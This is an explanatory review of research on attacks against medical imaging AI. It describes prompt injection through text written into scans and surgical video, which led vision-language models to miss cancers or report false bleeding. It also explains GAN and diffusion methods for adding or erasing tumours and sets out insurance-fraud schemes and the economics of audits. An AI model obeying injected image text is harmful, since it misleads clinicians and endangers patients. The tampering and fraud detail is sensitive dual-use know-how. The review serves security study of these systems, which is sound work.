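Vision-language models can also be fooled by text written in the image, which requires no calculation. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 18 images of confirmed, easily visible cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. They asked the models to describe the images and added an instruction to name the organ but state that it looks healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed request, in the image itself or in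 the image before it. Text in an image was large and clear, faint, or tiny.

| Model | Cancers missed, no instruction | Cancers missed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers' success rate is roughly the difference between the two columns, so unlike the rate in the GPT-4.1 study, it excludes errors the model would have made anyway. It ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. Faint and tiny text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as large text did. The Claude models missed far fewer cancers when the text was faint, possibly because they couldn't read it. An instruction placed in the previous image was less effective overall. The experiment was small, and because every image showed a cancer, it tested only whether an instruction could hide disease.

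Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested newer models on 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video, with tasks that included spotting bleeding, polyps and forgotten sponges. When false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and from 74% to 22% for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant than Google's older model, and it sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video. Text in a single frame reduced accuracy less.

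Staff in an operating theatre would surely notice a large false caption, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as information from the equipment. On ten clips that showed bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% without an attack to 93% with the disguised text and 77% with the obvious text. Either version cut o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. False text could also make a model report bleeding that wasn't there. On clips without bleeding, text announcing a bleed cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

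Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed results. On the bleeding clips with false text, it raised Qwen2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. The models made mistakes in the intermediate steps, such as when judging how the blood was flowing, so they weren't simply copying the caption into the final answer. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) lists studies that found related weaknesses with skin images and tissue slides. In the work on slides, the misleading text was accidental, not part of an attack.

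### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

The claim that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than photograph classifiers comes largely from Ma, Niu and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues and attacked them with full access to the models. When projected gradient descent could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, accuracy fell to 0% on the eye images and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on the skin images. With a limit of 0.3 of a level, accuracy on the chest X-rays was still only 0.6%. They wrote that attacks on photographs often require changes of more than 8 levels.

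However, the photograph figure comes from targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label out of many. The medical attacks only had to switch the answer between two labels. Photographs can also be easy to attack when any wrong answer will do. The one-step attack on the panda, for example, needed a change of less than two levels. Ma and colleagues found that attacks that accept any wrong answer get easier as the number of possible answers grows. With changes limited to 0.3 of a level, the one-step method reduced the chest classifier's accuracy to 16% with two possible diagnoses and 3% with four.

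Their other evidence is stronger. They moved some example images gradually in two adversarial directions and plotted the loss at each point. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed nearly flat around the photographs. They attribute this mainly to the networks, because ResNet-50 was designed to classify photographs of many kinds of object and may be far more complex than a yes-or-no medical question requires. They also suspect that the intricate texture of living tissue makes a network respond to areas unrelated to the disease, which gives an attacker more places to alter.

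The pathology experiments partly support the idea about texture. Smooth muscle, which looks dense and even under the microscope, resisted the universal pattern better than other tissue. But fat, which is mostly empty space, did not resist it as well, so texture can't be the whole explanation.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* lists further reasons from earlier research: medical scans follow standard views, their backgrounds look much alike, and labelled training images are scarce. A standard view could help an attacker reuse one pattern, because the heart appears in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. But a standard view doesn't seem necessary, since the pathology pattern worked on tissue tiles, which don't have one.

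Finlayson and colleagues' point about shared pretrained networks has better support. The pathology patterns did much more damage to the models used to make them than to the others, so an attacker who knows which foundation model a product uses has an advantage. But this isn't specific to medicine. Developers of photograph classifiers also reuse pretrained networks, and the attack on GPT-5.4's photograph captions relied on CLIP.

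Ambiguous diagnoses also help an attacker, because a borderline image starts close to the cut-off. In the earlier worked example, a mole with a score of −0.2 would need a tenth of the change needed for a mole with a score of −2. But Ma and colleagues reversed the diagnosis for almost every image, including clear cases, so an attacker with a copy of the network doesn't need ambiguity. Ambiguity probably matters more when the attack is weak.

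Medical images are harder to attack in one respect. Ghosh and colleagues note that noise stands out on greyscale scans, and the interns rated the image quality of a rival attack designed for ordinary pictures at only 1.5 out of 5. A fair comparison of medical and ordinary images would use the same kind of network, the same number of possible answers and the same goal for both. Without one, the safest conclusion is that medical classifiers, including the kidney cancer one that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested, are extremely fragile when the attacker has a copy of the model, but that nobody has shown the images to be the cause.

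### What laboratory attacks leave out

None of these experiments attacked a cleared diagnostic product. Wang and colleagues argue that proprietary and potentially FDA-regulated systems "can be compromised without access to the model", but they could download all seven foundation models in their main tests. The tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini come closer to an attack on a deployed product, because these are commercial services that the attackers could reach only from outside. But they are general-purpose models, so the results may not carry over to software built and validated for one kind of scan.

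A real product also processes an image before analysing it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so small increases and decreases partly cancel, and compression discards the kind of fine detail that many attacks depend on. When Ghosh and colleagues added random noise to their altered images or passed them through a compression-based filter, the attack's score fell from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. Blurring removed most of the effect of the pathology pattern, although the researchers could design a new pattern that survived it.

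Whole slides are also difficult to attack. The researchers added the pathology pattern to each tile after cutting up the slide, and the pattern has a faint grid that lines up with the blocks into which the model divides a tile. Someone who altered the slide file itself would have to guess where the software would cut, and a misaligned pattern might lose much of its effect. Slides also have little background for MedFocusLeak to alter.

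An attacker who can't query the target also can't tell which images have worked. If the 61% for GPT-4.1 were accurate, about four in ten attempts would fail. That could be acceptable to someone who sends in hundreds of images, but not to someone who wants one particular patient misdiagnosed. An attacker who can use the same product has better odds, because they can test altered images in private and send only one that works.

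## How are tumours and fractures added to or removed from scans?

An attacker can add or remove a tumour by repainting a small region of the scan to match the surrounding tissue, using a generative model (a neural network trained to produce new images). Similar models can create a complete X-ray showing a broken bone in a person who does not exist.

Unlike invisible noise, such a content edit makes the picture itself false. If a scan of a healthy lung is edited to show a convincing 14-millimetre nodule (a small round growth), a careful radiologist and a well-designed AI should both report it. Making the AI resistant to noise wouldn't help, because its answer would be correct for the image it received. The radiologist would see the same nodule, so no disagreement would prompt a second look.

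In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) edited CT scans of lungs. The edited scans misled three radiologists and a cancer-detection network that had won a $1 million competition.

### Why copying and pasting works badly

Mirsky and colleagues give several reasons why adding a tumour convincingly with ordinary photo-editing software would probably be difficult. A tumour copied from another patient's scan wouldn't match its new surroundings, because each CT scanner leaves its own local noise pattern. Copying a tumour within one scan avoids that problem but produces two identical tumours, which radiologists could notice because they look closely at each one. Tumours also tend to be attached to the lung wall or the airways, which are hard to redraw by hand. A CT scan is a stack of slices, often hundreds of them, so the fake has to keep a believable shape from each slice to the next.

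The researchers tested only their own method on radiologists, so these arguments are untested. But the arguments explain why that method redraws the tissue instead of moving it.

### Two networks trained against each other

CT-GAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an idea that Goodfellow, one of the three inventors of the fast gradient sign method, introduced with other colleagues in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability p that an image is fake. Training alternates between them:

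1. The discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch from the generator. Its loss is −ln(1 − p) for a real image and −ln(p) for a generated one, so lowering the loss makes it better at telling them apart.
2. The generator produces new images, and the discriminator scores them. The generator's loss is −ln(1 − p), so it falls when the discriminator takes a generated image for a real one.

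Early in training, the discriminator might give a crude fake a p of 99%, which means a loss of 4.6 for the generator. When the discriminator can only guess, p is 50% and the loss is 0.69. In the second step, the training algorithm calculates the slope of the loss for each pixel, as in an adversarial attack. It then uses those slopes to calculate the slope for each of the generator's weights, and adjusts the weights so that the next images are more convincing. Developers discard the discriminator when training ends.

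A basic GAN generates a whole image from random numbers. For in-painting, which fills in a missing part of an image, the generator instead receives a real image with a hole in it and returns the completed image. The discriminator receives the image with the hole and a completed version, and estimates whether the filling is original or generated. A nodule that looks realistic by itself but doesn't join up with the blood vessel beside it would therefore help the discriminator identify the filling as generated, which would raise the generator's loss.

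### How CT-GAN adds or removes a nodule

A full lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, but the GANs of 2019 could handle only about 2 million. Mirsky and colleagues avoided this limit by working on one small cube of tissue at a time, 32 voxels along each side. Their program blanks out a central cube, 16 voxels along each side, leaving seven-eighths of the tissue as context. The generator fills the hole, and the program returns the whole cube to the scan. More than 99.9% of the scan is still the patient's own anatomy, so comparing it with the patient's earlier scans would confirm that it belongs to the right person.

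The researchers trained one network to add cancer and another to remove it. The networks have the same design and differ only in their training images, which came from a public collection of 888 lung scans with nodules marked by radiologists. They trained the first network on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 millimetres across, and the second on 867 benign nodules less than 3 millimetres across. Flipping, shifting and rotating these samples produced 11,323 training examples for the first network and 58,089 for the second.

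Neither generator receives any information about what was in the hole. One was trained only to complete images of large nodules, so it will put a large nodule into healthy tissue. The other will fill the hole with nearly normal tissue even if the program has just cut out a tumour. To clear a whole scan, the program repeats the removal until it finds no nodule larger than 3 millimetres. A different kind of GAN, which converts a benign image into a malignant one without blanking anything out, failed to produce realistic cancer in three dimensions.

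The researchers chose the large nodules by size, so the first network learned what a suspicious nodule looks like, whether or not each one was cancerous. This makes little difference to someone reading the scan, who also has to judge by appearance, but a biopsy would find no tumour. A follow-up scan could also expose the fake. Doctors usually order one after finding a large nodule, because growth is a strong sign of cancer, so the attacker would have to alter that scan as well. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could imitate growth by training the network to produce nodules of a chosen diameter.

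Zhou and colleagues also used a GAN to alter their mammograms. Researchers have built many other medical GANs, mostly for harmless reasons. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that generated medical images to help develop diagnostic software, for which real images are often scarce. GANs produced the images in 119 of them. In recent years, though, more of the reviewed studies have used a newer method called diffusion.

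### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model produces images by removing noise. To train one, developers take a real image x₀ and mix it with random noise η:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · η

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. When aₜ is 0.99, each pixel keeps 99.5% of its original value, and the noise is at a tenth of its full strength. When aₜ is 0.01, the proportions are reversed and the picture is almost invisible. The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it, and the loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise η. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

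*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares GANs with diffusion models. GANs are fast, but they are hard to train and often produce too little variety. Diffusion models are slower because they need many steps, but their training is more stable. They learn to predict noise that the developers added, so the correct answer is always known, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that keeps changing.

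Many diffusion models save computing time by compressing the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, removing the noise there, and expanding the result into a full picture. These latent diffusion models can also follow written instructions. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. At each step, the network calculates how relevant each part of the prompt is to each part of the picture and uses the result to guide its estimate of the noise. Adding the word "fracture" to the prompt therefore changes the image produced from the same starting noise.

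A diffusion model can edit an existing scan in two ways. The first, in-painting, regenerates only a masked region and keeps the real pixels everywhere else. The second adds a moderate amount of noise to the whole image and then removes it, guided by a new prompt. This preserves the general anatomy but slightly changes every part of the image.

Mangussi and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of diffusion in-painting in medicine, mainly on MRI and CT scans. Common aims included removing artefacts and reconstructing "pseudo-healthy" tissue, such as estimating how a patient's brain would look without its tumour. A surgeon or developer might want such an image for comparison, but someone trying to hide the tumour would need the same image. Mangussi and colleagues also point out that the field lacks standard tests and has validated its methods on a narrow range of cases, so it is unclear how many of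 these reconstructions would satisfy a specialist.

General-purpose editing models that take typed instructions did less well in *MedEBench* (2025), which tested seven of them on 70 medical editing tasks using 1,182 pairs of real clinical images. The leading model could add a missing key to an everyday picture but had difficulty adding a missing tooth to a medical image.

### A text-guided attack on chest X-ray software

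A diffusion model can also fool a classifier without adding or removing a finding. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, add noise to a compressed version of a genuine X-ray and use Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, to remove it. The prompt is "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. A search then adjusts the text encoder, which changes the numbers that represent the prompt, until the target classifier misclassifies the rebuilt X-ray. The search needs the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

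The table compares the attack with three that change pixels directly. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that will reverse the classifier's answer. The AUC columns show how well three classifiers detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The last two columns measure how closely the altered images resemble the originals, averaged over this task and another that covers many diseases. SSIM compares local structure and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features extracted by a neural network and is 0 for identical images.

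| Attack | AUC, DenseNet | AUC, ResNet | AUC, EfficientNet | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Text-guided diffusion | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The text-guided attack reduced diagnostic performance the most and produced the images closest to the originals. On the multi-disease task, it lowered the AUC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. Its images also scored best on a third similarity measure, FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. They scored 51, against 63 for Carlini–Wagner and 86 for projected gradient descent (lower is better).

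Pal and colleagues define a successful attack as one that reverses the classifier's answer, but they report the AUC rather than the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The attack can't have succeeded on every image in the atelectasis test, because then every diseased X-ray would have scored below every healthy one and the AUC would have been 0.

The comparison with the older attacks also looks too favourable to the new attack. Finlayson and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, used projected gradient descent to cut classifiers' accuracy to 0% with changes too small to see. Here the same method barely changed ResNet's AUC, even though it left visible patterns in the images. The older attacks were evidently not run at full strength, so the experiment shows that the new attack works but not that it is stronger.

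A clinician also compared the images, and the diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images and 73.8% of those from the multi-disease task. This method therefore usually fools only the AI. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the rebuilding may have changed the visible signs of disease enough to count as a content edit. Some of those diagnoses may also have changed because clinicians don't always read the same X-ray the same way twice.

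### X-rays with no patient behind them

A wholly synthetic image is easier to make than a convincing edit because it doesn't have to fit anyone's anatomy. In *RoentGen*, Chambon and Bluethgen (2022) took a latent diffusion model pretrained on everyday pictures and trained it further on public chest X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. The resulting model generates chest X-rays from prompts written in the language of those reports. They intended it for training diagnostic software, and adding its images to real ones improved a classifier by 5%. A later model, described in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), was trained on about 960,000 pairs of images and descriptions and can work from annotations as well as text.

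General chatbots can now also make such images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which GPT-4o generated X-rays of chests, spines, hands and feet, some with fractures. Radiologists often failed to recognize them as fakes. The images tend to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical. The fractures are unusually clean and often cross only one side of the bone.

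Manipulating scans takes much less skill than it did in 2019. Mirsky and colleagues had to design two networks, prepare thousands of training examples from annotated scans, and train each network for 26 hours. They needed only one graphics card, and the finished program could alter a scan in milliseconds, so the main obstacle was expertise. RoentGen removed most of that obstacle for chest X-rays, because its developers released it as open-source software. According to heise online's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images*, a simple text prompt is now enough to invent a fracture or a tumour.

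Inventing an X-ray of a broken hand is much easier than altering a particular patient's CT scan, because the chatbot's X-rays are single flat images that don't show any particular person. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, told RSNA that synthetic CT and MRI scans were "the logical next step". CT-GAN had already altered CT scans seven years earlier, but only because it was trained for that one purpose and left almost all of the real scan in place.

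### When the AI still reports an erased lesion

Removing a lesion can fail in a way that adding one can't, because the AI may still report the lesion after it has been erased. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues found this in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026), which tested whether these models use the images they receive. They took 219 images with a marked lesion, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain MRI, and erased each lesion with an in-painting program. As a control, they used the same program to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. They then asked nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4, a yes-or-no question such as whether the image showed a polyp.

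| Image shown | Share on which the models reported a finding |
|---|---|
| Lesion present (original or control edit) | 82.9% to 88.8% |
| Lesion erased | 41.1% to 61.6% |
| Unedited image without a lesion | 9.0% to 30.9% |
| Blank grey image | 0% |

Something left in the erased images prompted the models to say yes, since the blank images rule out the possibility that they answered from the wording of the question. The cue could have been the surrounding tissue, a surgical instrument, traces of the edit or a remnant of the lesion, but the experiment couldn't separate these. Some lesions also leave signs outside their borders. For example, a brain tumour pushes neighbouring tissue aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on an ultrasound image.

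Gurram and colleagues checked whether the lesions had been fully erased by asking two specialists to read 212 images without knowing which were edited. A gastroenterologist read the colonoscopy images and a radiologist read the rest. Of the 36 erasures made with the program used in the main test, the specialists judged 20 to be free of the finding and reported it on the other 16. Some of those 16 may have been successful erasures, because the specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited images that were supposed to have none. The nine models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time on the 20 accepted erasures and 64.6% of the time on the other 16, so visible remnants probably explain some of the models' reports but not all of them.

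The result is provisional because it depends on 20 images and one specialist for each type, the gastroenterologist is one of the researchers, and more radiologists are still reading. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, the models reported the lesion on only 26% of the ten erasures that neither trainee had called abnormal. The uncertainty range was 10% to 42%, so the two rounds don't clearly contradict each other.

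Automatic erasure with a general-purpose program is therefore unreliable for someone trying to hide a tumour. A specialist may still see the lesion, and a chat model may report it even when the specialist doesn't. But an attacker could inspect each erasure and discard the bad ones, and a network trained for one kind of lesion erases it more reliably. In the detailed results from Mirsky and colleagues, the cancer-detection network still reported cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules they had removed, although they write that it was fooled every time. That 13% failure rate is well below the rate at which the chat models still reported erased lesions.

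The chat models' persistence also does little to protect the patient. The models reported findings on many genuine images that had no lesion, so a radiologist who sees nothing where a model reports a tumour has good reason to dismiss the report as another false alarm.

Correcting this fault could make removal attacks easier, because they rely on the model's answer changing when a lesion is erased. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control-edited images so that its answers would depend more on the lesion itself. It was correct on 84.9% of the images with a lesion, about as good as the commercial models, and reported a lesion in only 9.6% of the erased images. The training made the model more responsive to whether a lesion had been erased, but no better at detecting polyps in unedited colonoscopy pictures.

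## Why would anyone do it, and how would the insurance fraud work?

The most likely motive is money. A clinic could alter an image so that an insurer's software approves an operation the patient doesn't need, or an insurer could alter one to avoid paying for an operation the patient does need. Researchers proposed the best-known schemes in 2018 and 2019 as hypothetical examples. Whether such fraud would be profitable depends on how easily someone can fool the AI and on whether simpler kinds of fraud still work.

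### The proposed schemes

Dermatologists in the United States typically earn a fee for each procedure, so they earn more by removing more moles. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who went to prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They imagine an insurer that tries to prevent such fraud by running every skin photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying for surgical removal. A dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation too small to see to a photograph of a benign mole. The classifier would label the mole as melanoma, the insurer would pay, and the patient would have a needless operation.

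In another of their examples, the insurer is the attacker. Government guidelines might oblige it to pay for a vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, whenever an AI confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer could perturb mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. This seems harder to get away with than the dermatologist's scheme, because the clinic would still have the original image and could run it through the same software.

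A drug company could also manipulate a clinical trial. Researchers often use CT scans to measure tumour burden, the amount of tumour in a patient's body, as a sign of whether a cancer drug works. If a regulator accepted an AI's measurements, the company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that the AI would measure smaller tumours. It could even publish the scans, because nobody would see the change. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median revenue from a cancer drug is as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. In the *Science* article, they add that some researchers might do this to rescue a potentially life-saving product with borderline results. Their experiments only reversed yes-or-no diagnoses, though, so they don't show that noise can shift a measurement by a chosen amount. Faked shrinkage also wouldn't improve survival, so a trial that also counted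 deaths might contradict the scan results.

An eye doctor who fixed an adversarial patch to the camera lens could make an outside company's software report disease in every patient. The patch is already in the picture when the camera records it, so a digital fingerprint made of the file at that point would not reveal the tampering. But the patch would be visible in every photograph, and a clinic where every patient tests positive ought to attract attention.

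Mirsky and colleagues describe how an individual could commit insurance fraud. The person takes out disability or life insurance, stages a car accident and complains of being unable to work or sleep. They then add a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan and file a claim. Because this is a content edit, it could deceive a doctor as well as an AI, so the scheme does not depend on the insurer using AI. Mirsky and colleagues say such evidence is very hard to refute, but they tested their method only on lung nodules, and an insurer facing a large payout could ask the hospital for its own copy of the scan.

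Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, tested a similar fraud on mammograms. They trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant abnormalities, using a collection with only 116 suitable images, then attacked it with projected gradient descent. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 63% with ε at 0.006 and to 43% at 0.015. They argue that a woman with a benign tumour could use this attack to claim the larger payment due for cancer. However, these figures also include malignant abnormalities misclassified as benign, which would not help her claim. Doctors also normally confirm breast cancer with a biopsy, so a mammogram alone is unlikely to secure the payment. Amerirad and colleagues accept that the fraud would be easier to catch if the insurer had more medical information about the patient.

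### What clinics already do

Finlayson and colleagues base much of their case on existing billing practices, such as upcoding, which means billing for a costlier diagnosis or service than the true one. The *Science* article calls upcoding rampant and also mentions doctors who exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. It describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, but estimates vary widely. Amerirad and colleagues quote a US anti-fraud association's figure of 3% of health spending, which would be about $100 billion of the $3.3 trillion the country spent in 2016.

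Another practice falls into what the *Science* article calls a moral grey zone. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Like the dermatologist who picks a convenient camera angle, the doctor would state nothing false, but would leave out a true code to get the claim approved.

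The motive can even be to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer's risk software to refuse it. She could type particular phrases or billing codes into the record to guarantee approval.

In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson describes such billing games as "proto-adversarial attacks". Clinics have the resources for them. According to his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, hospitals spend up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing. Dentistry Today describes software from VideaHealth that selects the most clinically relevant images for a dental claim and writes a tailored explanation. Choosing the clearest evidence is legitimate, but a clinic could use similar software to pick the images an insurer's AI is most likely to approve, and an outsider would struggle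 to tell the difference.

### The escalation argument

The *Science* article explains how clinics might move from billing games to altered pixels. Each step is a response to the one before:

1. The insurer requires a melanoma classifier to confirm the diagnosis before it pays for an excision. Dishonest clinics send in genuine photographs of other patients' melanomas.
2. The insurer starts checking that each photograph shows the right patient, either with human auditors or with software. Swapped photographs stop working.
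3. The clinics perturb the right patient's own photograph, which still passes the identity check.

Some insurers can already check for reused images. InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough Allows Dental Insurers to Review* describes a product that creates a fingerprint for each dental claim and flags images that duplicate or nearly duplicate those in earlier claims. A perturbed X-ray of a new patient would pass this check because the insurer would have no earlier copy to compare it with.

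The move to perturbations is less certain, because the insurer could instead ask for the laboratory report on the removed mole, or the clinic could switch to a fraud that doesn't involve images.

A clinic might not need to alter the photographs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes the AI gets some wrong. Finlayson and colleagues' melanoma classifier misclassified about 12% of unaltered images. If it misjudged benign moles at that rate, a dermatologist who submitted every benign mole she saw would get about one in eight approved.

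### Why an attacker would choose borderline cases

A borderline image needs a smaller change and also protects the attacker if someone reviews the claim. A reviewer will know that something went wrong if the AI approved the removal of an obviously harmless freckle, but can't show that it made a mistake on a mole that dermatologists would disagree about. Metz and Smith (2019) quote Finlayson as saying that ambiguity and competing financial interests allow "high-stakes decisions to swing on very subtle bits of information".

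The clinic's approval rate across many claims could still expose it. Suppose honest dermatologists each submit 200 borderline photographs a year and the AI approves about half. Chance alone would usually put the number of approvals between 86 and 114. A dishonest dermatologist with 190 approvals would stand out, but one with 110 would not. Fraud that relies on borderline cases can therefore bring in only a modest extra income without becoming noticeable.

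### When the fraud would pay

For a single claim, the expected profit from fooling a payer's AI is roughly:

profit = s × g − c − d × F

Here s is the chance that the altered image wins approval for a claim the payer would otherwise refuse, g is the clinic's gain from an approval, c is the cost of making the image, d is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty. The fraud is worthwhile only if the payer's AI decides the claim, the fraudster can alter the file, audits are weak, and the profit exceeds what simpler fraud would bring in.

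If a clinician reads every image before the insurer pays, a perturbation that fools only the AI gains little. Dental insurers come closest to dropping that check, because software such as Overjet's approves some claims automatically. The rules may also favour a fraudster. A clinician must review a dental claim before the insurer can deny it on clinical grounds, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*, an announcement from a company that sells claim-review software. Insurers have too few reviewers to check every claim, so they typically spot-check. A fraudster whose image fools the AI would probably avoid human review.

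Most clinics can easily alter the image, because they take it and send it to the insurer themselves. Knowing which changes will work is harder. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reports that attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. A clinic could learn from which claims the insurer approves, but Finlayson writes that most clinicians he speaks to feel they get no formal feedback about how insurers decide.

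Still, the dermatologist loses little if an attempt fails. The insurer sees an ordinary photograph and refuses the claim, and she can try again with the next patient. Even with s at 0.33, the scheme could be profitable if the image is cheap to make and the risk of getting caught is low.

The risk of getting caught depends on the audits. If the insurer picks 1% of paid claims at random for a specialist to examine, a dermatologist with 300 fraudulent claims has only a 5% chance of having none picked. But if the specialist recognizes the fraud in just one in ten of the fraudulent claims examined, because the cases are borderline, the chance of escaping detection rises to 74%. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits for any AI system, partly because the results put a limit on how common successful attacks can be.

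Audits can miss far cruder fraud. The Florida dermatologist was evidently Michael Rosin, whose 22-year sentence Dermatology Times reported in *Derm sentenced to 22 years*. According to Ketner, in *Dermatologist Accused of Performing Thousands of Unnecessary Procedures for Higher Medicare Reimbursement*, he operated on almost all his patients over almost 30 years. He reported cancer in more than 99% of his skin biopsies, even when the slides contained gum or styrofoam.

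Audits are probably getting stronger. *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown Highlights Shift Toward AI-Assisted Investigative Techniques* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that the US Department of Justice increasingly uses data analytics and AI to find fraud, often before any money changes hands. Insurers also use AI to automate their own audits, according to Gale's *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (2026).

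A perturbation is risky in an audit because someone may compare the submitted photograph with the original. The clinic would then struggle to explain why one copy contains calculated noise, whereas it can blame a wrong billing code on a clerk. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* suggests that a less noticeable change may make it easier for an attacker to deny wrongdoing, but this works only until someone compares the two copies.

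### Are there easier ways to cheat?

The requirement that simpler fraud no longer works is the hardest to meet. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Axios when the *Science* article appeared. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that altering a scan undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's medical record to get the same result.

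*Motivating the Rules of the Game* extends the objection beyond medicine. It describes a search for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attacker would need an undetectable change, but the search found no compelling example. A criminal could perturb a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looked at it would see the discrepancy and reverse the payment. Ordinary forgery might work better because it fools the teller too. There is some support for this view in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

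Recent prosecutions suggest that simple fraud remains profitable. Prosecutors charged 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in allegedly false claims, according to *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026), a summary from the US health department's inspector general. The summary attributes over $4 billion of this to schemes in South Florida involving medical equipment, skin substitutes and wound care products.

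Hospitals may also be able to raise their income through billing software. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that aggressive AI-assisted coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending. The association, which represents insurers, found a sharp rise in maternity patients recorded as having severe anaemia from blood loss. Many of these patients never received the expected treatment, such as a transfusion.

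Hospitals reject this accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the increase in costly diagnoses largely to patients being older and sicker. It also accuses some insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reviewing the medical records. Both associations have money at stake, so neither account is neutral. But if the hospitals are right, an insurer that wants to pay for fewer eye operations could use such tools, which would be much simpler than perturbing retinal images.

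The first of Finlayson and colleagues' two main replies is the escalation argument. They assume that the insurer already demands an image, so a false code is no longer enough, and that it may already check for swapped or reused images. This is a reasonable answer to Raff and colleagues, whose comparison fits an outsider who breaks into a hospital's records better than a dermatologist who sends in her own photographs. However, with this reply Finlayson and colleagues defend a prediction about what could happen once insurers block simpler fraud, without showing that insurers have blocked it.

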